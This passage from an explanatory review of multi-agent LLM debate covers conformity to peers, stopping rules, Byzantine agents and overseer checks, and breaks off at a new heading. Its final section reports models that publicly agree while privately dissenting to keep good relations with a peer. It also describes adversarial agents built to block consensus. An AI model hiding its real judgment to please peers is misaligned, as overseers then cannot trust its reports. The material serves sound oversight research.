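Experiments can also vary what the peers say. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, scripted peers for 23 open models and counted how often a model dropped a correct answer for the peers' wrong one. On MMLU, models did this in 11.2% of cases with one wrong peer and in 22.8% with a unanimous group of four. When the group added a one-line reason, the rate rose to 24.9%. When the group instead stated the wrong answer with great certainty, the rate fell to 18.6%.

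The experiment had no control in which models answered a second time without peers. But when models facing the group of four abandoned a correct answer, they switched to the option the peers had named 83.6% of the time. If the models had merely been unstable, their new answers should have been spread more evenly over the three wrong options.

The type of question mattered more than the number of peers. The same group of four peers overturned 71.0% of correct answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model can check a calculation by redoing it but can't check an uncertain date that way, so an overseer should expect a lot of conformity on factual questions unless the agents can look things up.

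Some of this influence may depend little on whether the answer comes from a peer. Hu and Qu asked six small models a question, showed them a block of text and asked again. When the text simply asked them to double-check, the models abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers. When it repeated a wrong answer six times ("The answer is B") without naming a speaker, they abandoned 66.5%. Attributing the six lines to numbered persons lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Putting the same wrong answer in what looked like a corrupted log file had about as much effect as the unattributed lines.

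This suggests adding a fourth run to the matched design, one that repeats the peers' answers without naming who gave them. If agents change their answers just as often, the repeated text is enough to explain the change. An easy fix could then be to show each distinct answer once instead of once per agent.

Reasons need a similar check, because an agent that changes its answer after reading an argument may not have followed the argument. Hao and colleagues took 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. When the peer gave no explanation, GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64.4% of cases. When the peer added two paragraphs of filler, saying for instance that the option fitted the overall context of the question, the figure rose to 78.2%. When the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question itself, the figure was 87.0%.

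DeepSeek-V4-Flash reacted differently. It adopted the bare answer in 20.0% of cases, the answer with filler in 11.8% and the answer with a false argument in 37.2%. The filler and the arguments differed in length, so the comparison is not exact. Still, replacing a peer's reasoning with filler is a good test of the gym group. If the three agents still switch to "no fee", the clause was not the reason they switched.

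### Changing who the peers are

In an ordinary debate prompt, an agent can tell its own answer from its peers' answers. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much this affects the agent's response by removing the labels that show who gave each answer. The paper also extended the urn model from *Debate or Vote* so that an agent can add more balls for a peer's answer than for its own.

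Suppose an agent and its one peer disagree. Let *a* be the number of balls the agent already holds for an answer, and *w* the number it adds on reading that answer. The gap between its chance of adopting the peer's answer and its chance of keeping its own is then

gap = [(*a*(peer) − *a*(own)) + (*w*(peer) − *w*(own))] / total number of balls.

The first difference reflects what the agent already believed, and the second reflects only whose answer it was. For example, an agent might start with three balls for each answer, then add four for its peer's and one for its own. It now has seven balls for its peer's answer and four for its own, so the gap is 3 out of 11, or about 0.27. If it cannot tell which answer is its own, it has to add the same number for both, and the gap is zero.

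When the agents are copies of one model, the first difference should average about zero over many questions, so a large gap suggests that the labels are influencing their answers. With Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, the gap was 0.608 with labels and 0.024 without them. A gap near zero means that the agents took their peer's answer about as often as they kept their own, not that they stopped changing their answers. Most of the models that Choi and colleagues tested favoured their peers' answers, though Mistral-7B favoured its own on school mathematics.

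Labels can also divide the peers into groups. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on questions from nine tasks, ranging from comparing line lengths to logical deduction. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly alone. They then asked each question again in a fresh prompt, below the answers of seven scripted peers who all chose the same wrong option, and counted the model as conforming if it chose that option too.

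When peers had no labels, the models conformed to a wrong majority in 13.3% of trials. The researchers then told each model that it belonged to a group, and labelled every peer as a member of the same group or of another one. The groups were AI assistants and humans, two families of models, or simply "Group Blue" and "Group Green". On average across the three divisions, conformity rose to 16.7% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it came from the other one. The colour labels meant the least but produced the largest drop, to 4.2%. The exception was human peers, whom the models followed about as often as unlabelled ones.

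Soffer and colleagues also didn't collect a second answer without peers, so some of the 13.3% may be due to instability. This matters less when comparing labels, because the questions and the peers' answers were the same under each label.

They also tested an ally by having one of the seven peers give the right answer. One ally was enough to cut errors sharply in Asch's experiments, but the models' average conformity hardly moved, from 13.3% to 14.1%. The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally, and five of the smaller ones conformed more. With labels, the ally's group made a difference:

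| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A correct answer from an outsider thus made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. This could matter when a company mixes models from several suppliers and labels each message with its source.

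Other experiments had conflicting results on whether an ally reduces conformity. Hussain and Nielbo found that one correct dissenter lowered conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. Their groups were smaller, so the dissenter made up a larger share of the peers. But in one BenchForm setting, a single dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate from about 30% to 39.9%. So if adding an ally changes nothing, an overseer cannot conclude that the agents were free of peer pressure.

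Claims of trustworthiness had larger effects than group labels. When the prompt didn't specify the model's own status, conformity was 19.6% if the wrong majority was labelled as safety-aligned or safety-audited, and 6.2% if it was labelled as lacking that credential. The prompt gave no evidence for the credential.

The easiest version of this test keeps every answer the same and swaps the labels. In a group with a stable consensus, the result should not depend on which agents the prompt labels as experts, insiders or humans. Soffer and colleagues found that asking models to reason before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and removed most of the label effects. An overseer should therefore test the agents with the same reasoning setting they will use in their work, particularly if they will answer without reasoning to save money.

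### When following the others is right

So far, it may seem that a good agent never moves towards the majority. But in many cases it should. Take the odds from the insurance example again, with independent agents that are each right 70% of the time. One agent answers "fee" and then learns that its four peers all answered "no fee". The odds in favour of "no fee" are

(0.7/0.3)⁴ × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 12.7 to 1,

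or a probability of 93%. An agent that stood its ground here would nearly always be wrong. If three of the peers had copied the fourth, the odds would be even.

Strict conformity can therefore be good reasoning. In the matched design, the peers' answers come from round 0, before any agent could copy another, so the agent has some reason to treat them as separate evidence. That reason is weaker if the agents are likely to share errors or if the peers are less able than the agent. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone on MMLU and Mistral-7B scored 34.0%. The answers of two Mistral agents should not outweigh GPT-4o-mini's own, but the debate prompt gave it no information about their ability.

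The agents in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* followed right answers somewhat more readily than wrong ones. This comparison covers only stable agents, which kept the same answer in the control. Of those that started out wrong and had at least one peer with the right answer, 33.1% adopted that answer after seeing it. Of those that started out right, 24.4% adopted a wrong answer. Both figures adjust for how many peers shared the agent's first answer. The overall numbers of corrections and new errors are closer together than these rates because 49.2% of the stable agents that started out wrong had no peer with the right answer to follow.

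A further experiment controlled the answers of four peers for 250 agents that had started out wrong. When none of the peers was correct, 5.6% of the agents ended up right. That share rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four small models with six scripted peers and found that unanimous peers did more to mislead the models than to correct them. Models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were mixed and 62.9% when the peers were unanimously wrong. Unanimously right peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% with mixed peers to 51.5%.

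Part of that contrast comes from the comparison group, in which three of the six peers already gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different answer. Making the group unanimously right adds three votes to an answer that was already ahead, while making it unanimously wrong removes those three votes and gives all six to one wrong answer. The questions that a model first gets wrong are also harder on average, as Qu and colleagues note. Some models also followed unanimous peers whether those peers were right or wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when all its peers were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when all its peers were right.

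In both experiments, following peers corrected some errors and introduced others, so making agents more stubborn also prevents some corrections. When Hao and colleagues told the agents most likely to follow a peer to change their answers only for a concrete reason, new errors fell by 1.4 percentage points and corrections fell by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off in prompts designed to prevent conformity. They scored each prompt on how often models kept a right answer when their peers were wrong, and how often models adopted a right answer from correct peers. Every prompt that demanded an immediate answer raised one score and lowered the other. On MMLU, for example, asking models to reflect made them keep right answers 7.9 percentage points more often, but accept corrections 15.3 points less often.

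Asking models to work through the question step by step was the only method that improved both scores. They rose by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. On harder science questions and on factual recall, it had the same trade-off as the other methods. An agent needs something to check its peers' answers against, such as a calculation it can do or a contract it can open. Without such a check, an instruction to be independent makes it reject good corrections along with bad ones.

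## Checking whether agreement lasts over further rounds

In the arithmetic example from the first section, the agents answered 17, 17 and 13 in one round and 13, 17 and 13 in the next, so the majority changed from a wrong answer to the right one. The obvious check is to let the debate continue and see whether the agents keep their answer.

Ruan and colleagues, who give this example, turned the check into a stopping rule for a system called Aegean. The system borrows from older protocols that let a group of computers settle on one value even when some of them crash. In those protocols, a value is final once a majority of the computers accepts it, but agreement among a majority of agents is not final, because any agent may change its answer after reading the others'.

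### Waiting for a majority to hold

In Aegean, one agent acts as the leader. It collects the first answers, sends them to all the agents along with the reasoning behind them, and collects the new answers. This repeats every round. The overseer chooses two numbers in advance: the *support threshold* *k*, which is how many agents must agree, and the *stability horizon* *h*, which is how many rounds in a row they must do so. If *k* is more than half of the group, the rule works like this:

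1. After each round, count how many agents gave each answer.
2. If no answer has *k* supporters, set the counter to 0.
3. If an answer has *k* supporters and also had them in the previous round, add 1 to the counter. If it has only now reached *k*, set the counter to 1.
4. Accept the answer when the counter reaches *h*.

Ruan and colleagues trace two cases with three agents, *k* = 2 and *h* = 2.

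| Round | Fast case | Counter | Slow case | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two agents answer 13 | 1 | Two agents answer 17 | 1 |
| 2 | Two agents answer 13 | 2, accept 13 | Two agents answer 13 | 1, after a reset |
| 3 | | | Two agents answer 13 | 2, accept 13 |

With *h* = 1, the slow case would have ended in round 1 with the wrong answer.

With three models and *k* = 2, waiting one more round raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 85% at *h* = 1 to about 98% at *h* = 2. Horizons of 3 and 4 rounds brought no further gain, although the average time per problem rose from 4.8 seconds at *h* = 1 to 9.7 seconds at *h* = 4. The experiment had no control in which agents tried again without peers, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt rather than from discussion.

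Requiring more models to agree helped less. With five models working on olympiad mathematics problems, accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or all five had to agree, but requiring all five took 26% longer than requiring three.

The simplest rule is to stop at the first unanimous answer (*h* = 1, with *k* equal to the size of the group). In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), this rule ended debates after 1.36 to 1.81 rounds on average, depending on the subject. When it stopped a debate before the final round, the answer was right 67.9% of the time in the worst subject and 94.9% in the best. A more cautious rule in the same paper left more cases undecided but was right more often on the cases it decided.

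Aegean's rule counts supporters without checking who they are, so an answer can pass even if one agent abandons it while another adopts it. Aegean also cancels agents that are still working once enough others agree. This can save a lot of time, since the fastest model took 5.8 seconds per round on AIME mathematics problems and the slowest took 370.6 seconds. But an objection from a slow agent may come too late to count.

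### What the guarantee assumes

Ruan and colleagues prove that the quality of Aegean's output never falls from one round to the next. They also prove that the output is at least as good as the best first answer from some majority of the agents. Both proofs assume that an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. If *S* is the set of solutions, *R*(*S*) the agent's new solution and *Q* a measure of quality, the assumption is

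*Q*(*R*(*S*)) ≥ *Q*(*s*) for every solution *s* in *S*.

This is a very strong assumption. When answers are either right or wrong, it means that one right answer in the set makes every agent right in the next round. It fails in the example with 17, 17 and 13, where the second agent read the correct answer and still gave 17.

The evidence for the assumption comes from one pairing of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with a weak one, Llama-3.1-8B. Each read the other's solutions and answered again. On AIME problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%, while DeepSeek's stayed about the same (70% before and 72% after). This suggests that a strong model can resist a weak one's mistakes. But Llama would have scored at least 70%, DeepSeek's initial accuracy, if it had always matched the best solution it read. It fell more than 15 percentage points short. The test also leaves out the most common kind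 of debate, in which the agents are about equally able.

Other experiments found many changes from right to wrong answers. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's mathematics debates, for example, Ministral's agents abandoned 70.0% of their right answers. Discussion can also break up a majority without producing a new one. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of ordinary debate among three agents raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one set of questions, and from 5.6% to 14.2% on another. When agents had to name a ground for each claim, only 0.4% of questions in each set lacked a majority.

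Without the assumption, Aegean's rule still screens out majorities that last fewer than *h* rounds. But if two of three agents answer 17 twice in a row, the rule accepts 17.

### Adding up a judge's scores

Aegean's rule checks only whether an answer has enough support, whereas *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) measures how closely the agents agree. After each round, a judge model reads their latest positions and scores their agreement from 0 to 1. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, then determines whether the scores so far justify stopping.

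The test needs to know in advance which scores to expect when the agents have converged and which to expect when they have not. For each new score, it computes

ln(probability of this score if converged / probability of this score if not converged)

and adds the result to a running total. A high total favours convergence and a low one counts against it. If the overseer accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, the boundaries are plus and minus ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.94. At the upper boundary, the evidence is 19 times as likely if the agents have converged. The debate stops when the total crosses either boundary, or after eight rounds if it crosses neither.

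Morandi's worked example uses assumed average scores of 0.67 for converged debates and 0.37 for the others. With these averages, a first score of 0.85 is about 111 times as likely if the agents have converged as if they have not. It adds 4.71 to the total, which passes the stopping threshold of 2.94, so the debate stops after one round. A first score of 0.20 lowers the total by 3.93, and the debate stops with a finding of no consensus. A score of 0.60 adds only about 0.90, so the agents would need four such rounds to reach a total of 3.58 and stop.

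The 5% error rates hold only if each score is new evidence. In the case with four middling scores, the judge may be scoring the same half-settled disagreement four times. Morandi simulated this by making each round's score depend on the previous one. When the scores were uncorrelated, the test made the two kinds of error in 1.5% and 1.7% of cases. With a correlation of 0.6, the rates rose to 6.5% and 7.2%, both above 5%. Morandi thinks correlations between 0.2 and 0.5 are plausible in real debates.

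Morandi then tried the test on debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 also acting as the judge. This time the two sets of expected scores came from real debates on 40 separate questions per benchmark, sorted by whether the final answer was right, so the test was meant to detect agreement on right answers specifically.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
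|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vote on first answers | 99.0% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | Vote on first answers | 94.4% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| MMLU | Five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

The test nearly always stopped after one round on GSM8K, but it ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of MMLU questions. The difference comes from the judge's scores, which averaged 0.85 for right answers and 0.38 for wrong ones on GSM8K, but 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones on MMLU. When the agents all choose option C, the judge gives a high agreement score whether or not C is correct, so the running total hardly moves. Wrong answers to arithmetic problems can vary much more than wrong multiple-choice answers.

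The GSM8K result is less reliable than it looks because the expected scores for wrong answers probably come from only one or two debates. If debates are right on 99% of questions, 40 questions will contain fewer than one wrong debate on average. On both benchmarks, voting on the first answers was at least as accurate as the test and used less compute, though none of the accuracy differences was statistically significant.

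Morandi sees the MMLU result as a useful warning, which seems fair. Before relying on the judge's scores, one can compare them on a few dozen questions with known answers to see whether they distinguish correct agreement from incorrect agreement. If they don't, more rounds of scoring won't help.

### Tracking a whole set of questions

An overseer can also check when further rounds stop changing the overall results. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model debate evaluation tasks, such as deciding which of two responses is better. After each round, they counted how many of the seven agents were right on each question. They fitted a smooth curve to these counts and compared it with the previous round's curve.

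The comparison uses the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, suppose fewer than half of the agents are right on 40% of questions in one round and on 30% in the next. The gap at that point is 0.10, so the statistic is at least that large. The procedure stops when the statistic is below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. Requiring two rounds was sensible because, with Gemini-2.0-Flash on one set of questions, the statistic fell below 0.05 by round 3, rose again and settled only from round 6.

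The method ended debates after two to eight rounds, depending on the model and questions, with accuracy at most about 1 percentage point below that of the full ten rounds. But it detects when debate has stopped changing the results, whether or not the changes improved them. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether statements about sport were plausible, a vote without debate scored 81.8% and ten rounds of debate scored 74.0%. The method stopped the debate after seven rounds, when accuracy was 73.7%, so it correctly detected a stable result that was worse than the vote without debate.

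Hu and colleagues also show that groups can quickly agree on wrong answers. On JudgeBench, a set of paired responses, the number of correct agents in each group varied widely at first, but by round 2 most groups had either all seven right or none. The best model's debates ended with the right answer on only 68.1% of these questions, so many of the unanimous groups must have been wrong.

An overseer cannot use this statistic on a single new question, because it requires a set of questions with known answers. It is better suited to choosing the number of rounds in advance, using test questions similar to the real ones. Even then, it can miss changes that cancel out. If one group moves from seven right answers to none while another moves from none to seven, the distribution stays the same. Some of the measured stability may also arise because the debate procedure that Hu and colleagues describe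 ends once all agents agree, and a finished debate can't change its number of right answers.

### Measuring how far answers are spread

Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, stop a debate when the agents' answers are concentrated enough. They measure concentration with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a share *pᵢ* of the agents chooses answer *i*, the entropy in bits is

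*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

It is 0 when all agents agree and highest when they spread evenly over all the options. The debate stops, and the most popular answer wins, when *H* falls below

*H*max × (1 − e^(−0.14*n*)),

where *n* is the number of agents and *H*max is the highest possible entropy. Bilgin and colleagues chose the constant 0.14 because it gave the best accuracy on 100 MMLU questions. The threshold rises with the number of agents, so larger groups can stop with more disagreement.

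With three agents and four options, the threshold is 0.69 bits. A 2 to 1 split has an entropy of 0.92, so only unanimity ends the debate. With seven agents, the threshold is 1.25 bits and the rule becomes much more lenient:

| Split among seven agents | Entropy in bits | Result with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 6–1 | 0.59 | Stop |
| 4–3 | 0.99 | Stop |
| 5–1–1 | 1.15 | Stop |
| 4–2–1 | 1.38 | Continue |
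| 3–2–2 | 1.56 | Continue |

Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread, not how safe the leading answer is. A 4–3 split therefore counts as more settled than a 5–1–1 split, even though one changed answer could reverse the 4–3 result but not the 5–1–1 result. With ten options, the threshold for seven agents rises to 2.08 bits, so a 2–2–2–1 split, with an entropy of 1.95 bits, would stop the debate even though three answers tie for first place.

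The entropy rule's leniency helps to explain why it uses few tokens. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, seven Llama-3.1-8B agents produced an average of 1,860 tokens with the entropy rule and 2,602 when they stopped at the first majority. Accuracy was 47.0% with the entropy rule and 46.4% with the first-majority rule, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs.

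The entropy rule uses only the current round, so it does not test whether agreement lasts. Bilgin and colleagues tried another method that comes closer to testing this. If the agents are not unanimous after round 1, a stronger model scores their arguments in rounds 1 and 2, and the debate ends if the same answer scores highest in both rounds. Three small Phi-4 agents reached 67.2% on MMLU this way, compared with 60.4% when they stopped at the first majority. The stronger model's own knowledge may account for much of that gain.

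The four methods therefore answer different questions, and calling all of them stability checks would be misleading.

| Method | What it measures | Applies to | Use of known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues' rule | Whether an answer keeps *k* supporters for *h* rounds | One debate | None |
| Morandi's sequential test | Total evidence from a judge's agreement scores | One debate | To set the expected scores |
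| Hu and colleagues' statistic | How much the number of right agents changes between rounds | A whole set of questions | In every round |
| Bilgin and colleagues' entropy | How widely answers are spread in one round | One debate | To choose the constant |

### Groups that never settle

All of these rules require the agents to eventually agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents do so when they have no stake in the outcome. Four, eight or sixteen copies of a Qwen3 model each received a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop and every agent held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers. A run that had not succeeded after 50 rounds counted as a failure.

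No number was better than another, so the agents could have succeeded by all adopting the lowest one. Yet only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and the one with 8 billion in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

Most failed runs reached the time limit rather than stopping with different numbers. This may have been partly because agents avoided ending them. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention malicious agents, but in 59.1% when it said that some might be present, although none were. Because a run also needed votes to stop, some groups may have held the same number without ending the run. An overseer therefore can't assume that a group disagrees just because it hasn't declared agreement.

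Berdoz and colleagues then added agents instructed to prevent agreement, which computer scientists call *Byzantine* agents. Even one among eight honest agents sharply reduced success. Groups usually failed by not finishing, and rarely stopped on an invalid result. These Byzantine agents had to send everyone the same message, so they were weaker than those in the classical theory, which can tell different agents different things.

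Classical theory shows that a procedure for reaching agreement exists if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty and everyone can communicate with everyone else, but agents won't necessarily find it by talking. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested one remedy from distributed computing with 15 honest agents built on Llama-3.2-3B and a varying number of faulty ones.

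The remedy is to filter the proposals before each honest agent sees them. If up to *f* agents may be faulty, software removes the *f* lowest and the *f* highest proposals. For example, if one agent may be faulty and the proposals are 2, 21, 22, 22, 23, 24 and 49, the software removes 2 and 49, and the agent chooses its next number after seeing only the middle five.

With the filter, groups agreed in nearly 100% of trials. Adding rounds without the filter did not have the same effect. With six faulty agents, groups failed in every trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With two faulty agents, they succeeded in 40%, 70% and 20% of trials respectively, but each figure comes from only ten trials. The filter also raised agreement from 60% to 100% when no agent was faulty and it was set to remove six values from each end.

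That last result also suggests how the filter works. With 15 agents, removing 12 of the 15 proposals leaves only the middle three, and agents that all see nearly the same three numbers can easily agree. The faulty agents in this experiment also pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter is designed to remove proposals. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer attacker could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range.

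The filter restores agreement regardless of whether the answer is right. If the answers are 17, 17 and 13, removing one value from each end leaves only 17 and discards the correct answer, 13. This does no harm when any number will do, but most questions that an overseer cares about have a right answer. Many also have answers with no highest or lowest value to remove, such as "fee" and "no fee", so the filter would need a different design before it could help with contracts.

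### Why repeated answers are weak evidence

When groups settle, their agreement often lasts. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents debated whether documents were relevant to search queries. Researchers made the agents keep debating in 651 cases where they had agreed in round 1. The agreement held in 96.5% of these cases after round 2 and in 96.0% after round 5. Extra rounds did not consistently reduce the share of agreements that were wrong. In cases that were still ambiguous after round 2, further debate made agents more likely to wrongly call documents irrelevant.

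When nearly all agreements last, persistence can reveal little about which ones are correct. Suppose that 20 of 100 agreements are wrong and 96 of the 100 last. Even if all four that break up are wrong, 16 of the 96 that last are also wrong, so the check lowers the error rate only from 20% to 16.7%. It helps less if any of those four were right.

Persistence is so common partly because each round depends on the one before it. In round 3, each agent reads answers from round 2, which the agents wrote after reading answers from round 1. If the agents settle on a mistake early, they read it again before each later answer. Once all five agents answer "fee", each sees four peers giving that answer, and often its own earlier answer too. Another unanimous round is then mainly evidence that agents tend to repeat a unanimous answer.

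*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that when groups of three agents began with a 2 to 1 split and ended up unanimous, the original majority won in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, and often won even when it was wrong. Agents also changed their answers less and less as the debates went on. Agreement can therefore last many rounds because most agents started with the same answer in round 0 and nobody re-examined it later.

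An overseer should not treat five unanimous rounds as five independent confirmations, because errors in successive rounds may be correlated. If the correlation were 0.9, to pick a figure for illustration, the formula for effective votes from Kohli's study of nine models would make five rounds worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent observations.

Persistence is still worth checking, because one extra round takes little compute and can expose a majority like the one for 17. After that, the overseer will probably learn more by restarting the debate from the bare question than by extending it. A new debate does not start with the old one's early mistakes, although it can repeat errors that come from the models' training.

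## Comparing what agents say in the group with what they answer in private

Even many unanimous rounds cannot show whether the agents would give the same answer if their peers were not reading it. In the phone group from the first section, for example, two agents had found a cancellation fee that the group's report left out. An overseer can look for hidden disagreement like this by asking each agent the question again in private.

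### How to ask in private

After a round, the overseer's software copies an agent's prompt, adds the private question and records the reply, without adding the question or the reply to the debate. This is easy to do, but the reply depends on choices the overseer should state in advance.

Researchers who question agents in private must decide whether to leave the discussion in the prompt. A debate does not change a model's parameters, so an agent carries over only what is in the text it receives. Without that text, it answers as it did in round 0, which gives a baseline but cannot show whether the debate changed its answer. If the text is included, however, the agent may only be summarising what the group said. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, kept the last five rounds in the prompt and told agents to answer from "your knowledge and what was discussed". To check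 for summarising, they also asked some of the agents which answer they themselves believed and, in a separate call, which answer the group had settled on.

When agents speak in turn, a private answer collected before or after the round may differ from what the agent believed when it spoke. Suppose Agent 3 speaks in the middle of a round and says nothing definite. Agents 4 and 5 then argue for a false answer, and Agent 3 gives that answer in private after the round. Agent 3 may seem to have withheld its view when in fact it adopted that view only after speaking. A private answer from before the round would miss any effect of what Agents 1 and 2 said. Huang and colleagues paired each statement with the agent's private answer after the round. They then repeated the analysis using only pairs with no other agent's statement in between. For the first speaker in a round, they used the private answer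 from before the round, and for the last speaker, the one from after it.

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, asked for the private answer just before each public statement, with the same discussion in the prompt. In a debate where all agents answer at once, an overseer can collect both answers by sending each agent the same prompt twice and changing only the sentence about who will see the reply. Asking for both answers in one reply uses fewer calls, but the agent can then adjust one answer to fit the other.

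The private question also needs careful wording. YS asked agents what they "TRULY" thought and told them to be completely honest, which hints that their public statements might not be honest. A neutral question is safer, and the overseer should ask it twice because an agent's private answers can differ by chance.

### Four possible results

Suppose the visible majority in a contract debate answers "no fee". Each agent then falls into one of four cells.

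| | Answers "no fee" in private | Answers "fee" in private |
|---|---|---|
| Says "no fee" to the group | Agreement in both settings | Withheld dissent |
| Does not say "no fee" to the group | Unvoiced agreement | Dissent in both settings, open or silent |

Withheld dissent makes support for the majority's answer look broader to an overseer than it is, and unvoiced agreement makes it look narrower. Two rates summarise the table. The withholding rate (c) is the share of private dissenters who state the majority's answer in the group, and the internalization rate (a) is the share of agents stating that answer in the group who also give it in private.

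### Agents that go along only in public

*Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) reports an early experiment on withheld dissent. GPT-3.5-Turbo agents assigned different nationalities debated survey questions about international relations in groups of five, and each gave its opinion in private before and after the debate. Agents that started out alone against four others returned to their original opinion in 46.5% of cases. On average, these agents had expressed a different opinion 43% of the time during the debate, which Baltaji and colleagues interpret as conformity.

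Their private answers were also unstable. Even when all five agents had started with the same opinion, 29% gave a different one in private after the debate. Across all debates, 15.6% of the final private opinions matched neither the agent's first opinion nor anything anyone had said. A gap between a public and a private answer can therefore be noise rather than withheld dissent.

YS produced withheld dissent on a larger scale, with 64% to 94% of agents going along with a norm that their assigned private view opposed. After two rounds of discussion, YS inserted a message from an open dissenter, who voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else had them. YS counted a *cascade* if opposition had risen by more than 30 percentage points after two more rounds. Cascade rates were generally low, averaging 16% across all eight models, but GPT-4o had cascades in 48 of 100 scenarios. With a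 threshold of 10 points, the average rises to 35%.

YS also tried stronger messages on four of the models. The table gives the share of scenarios with a cascade.

| What the dissenter said | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have concerns" | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Several people share my concerns in private | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| An anonymous poll found that 80% of us are opposed | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

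In separate runs, YS asked agents after the discussion how many of the group were privately opposed. The average estimate was 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. The poll gave agents the true figure, but it had less effect on GPT-4o and Llama than a vague reference to several others. Misjudging the majority therefore cannot be the only reason the agents held back.

The experiment has several limits. The prompt gave agents both their private view and the goal of fitting in, so an agent that spoke mildly may have been playing its assigned part well. Most agents still conformed when YS removed that goal and the text suggesting that a dissenter would be alone. But the prompt apparently still described who had endorsed the norm, and YS had asked for scenarios in which that endorsement made dissent socially risky. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, even conformed more without the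 two passages (89.3%) than with them (79.0%). The keyword scorer also counted neutral statements as conforming. YS asked for the agents' own views only before the discussion, so the experiment cannot show whether they still held those views when they spoke.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues avoided that last problem by asking at every turn. They had two copies of a model discuss a decision for five rounds: whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. The agents' roles gave them reasons to take opposite sides. No prompt told the agents to agree, but in some runs the prompt also gave the first agent a professional reason to stay on good terms with the second, such as a past favour or an upcoming grant application.

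The first agent's public and private decisions differed in 2.8% of turns without the extra reason and 39.9% with it. When the added background supported the agent's own side, they differed in only 0.5% of turns, so the increase was not just due to a longer prompt. In one private reply, an agent said it had "publicly aligned with the committee", partly to honour its sponsor's influence, although it still found the evidence for promotion insufficient.

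The results varied widely between models. The table shows results for four of the ten models when the prompt described a future benefit from good relations. The first two columns show how often the first agent agreed with the second agent's public position.

| Model | Agreed in public | Agreed in private | Public and private decisions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
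| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

In the last row, Flash-Lite's public and private decisions always matched, but the promised benefit made it agree with the other agent about three times as often in both. An overseer who compares only public with private answers would miss this effect, but rerunning the debate without the passage about the benefit would reveal it.

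### Agents that change their answer without saying so

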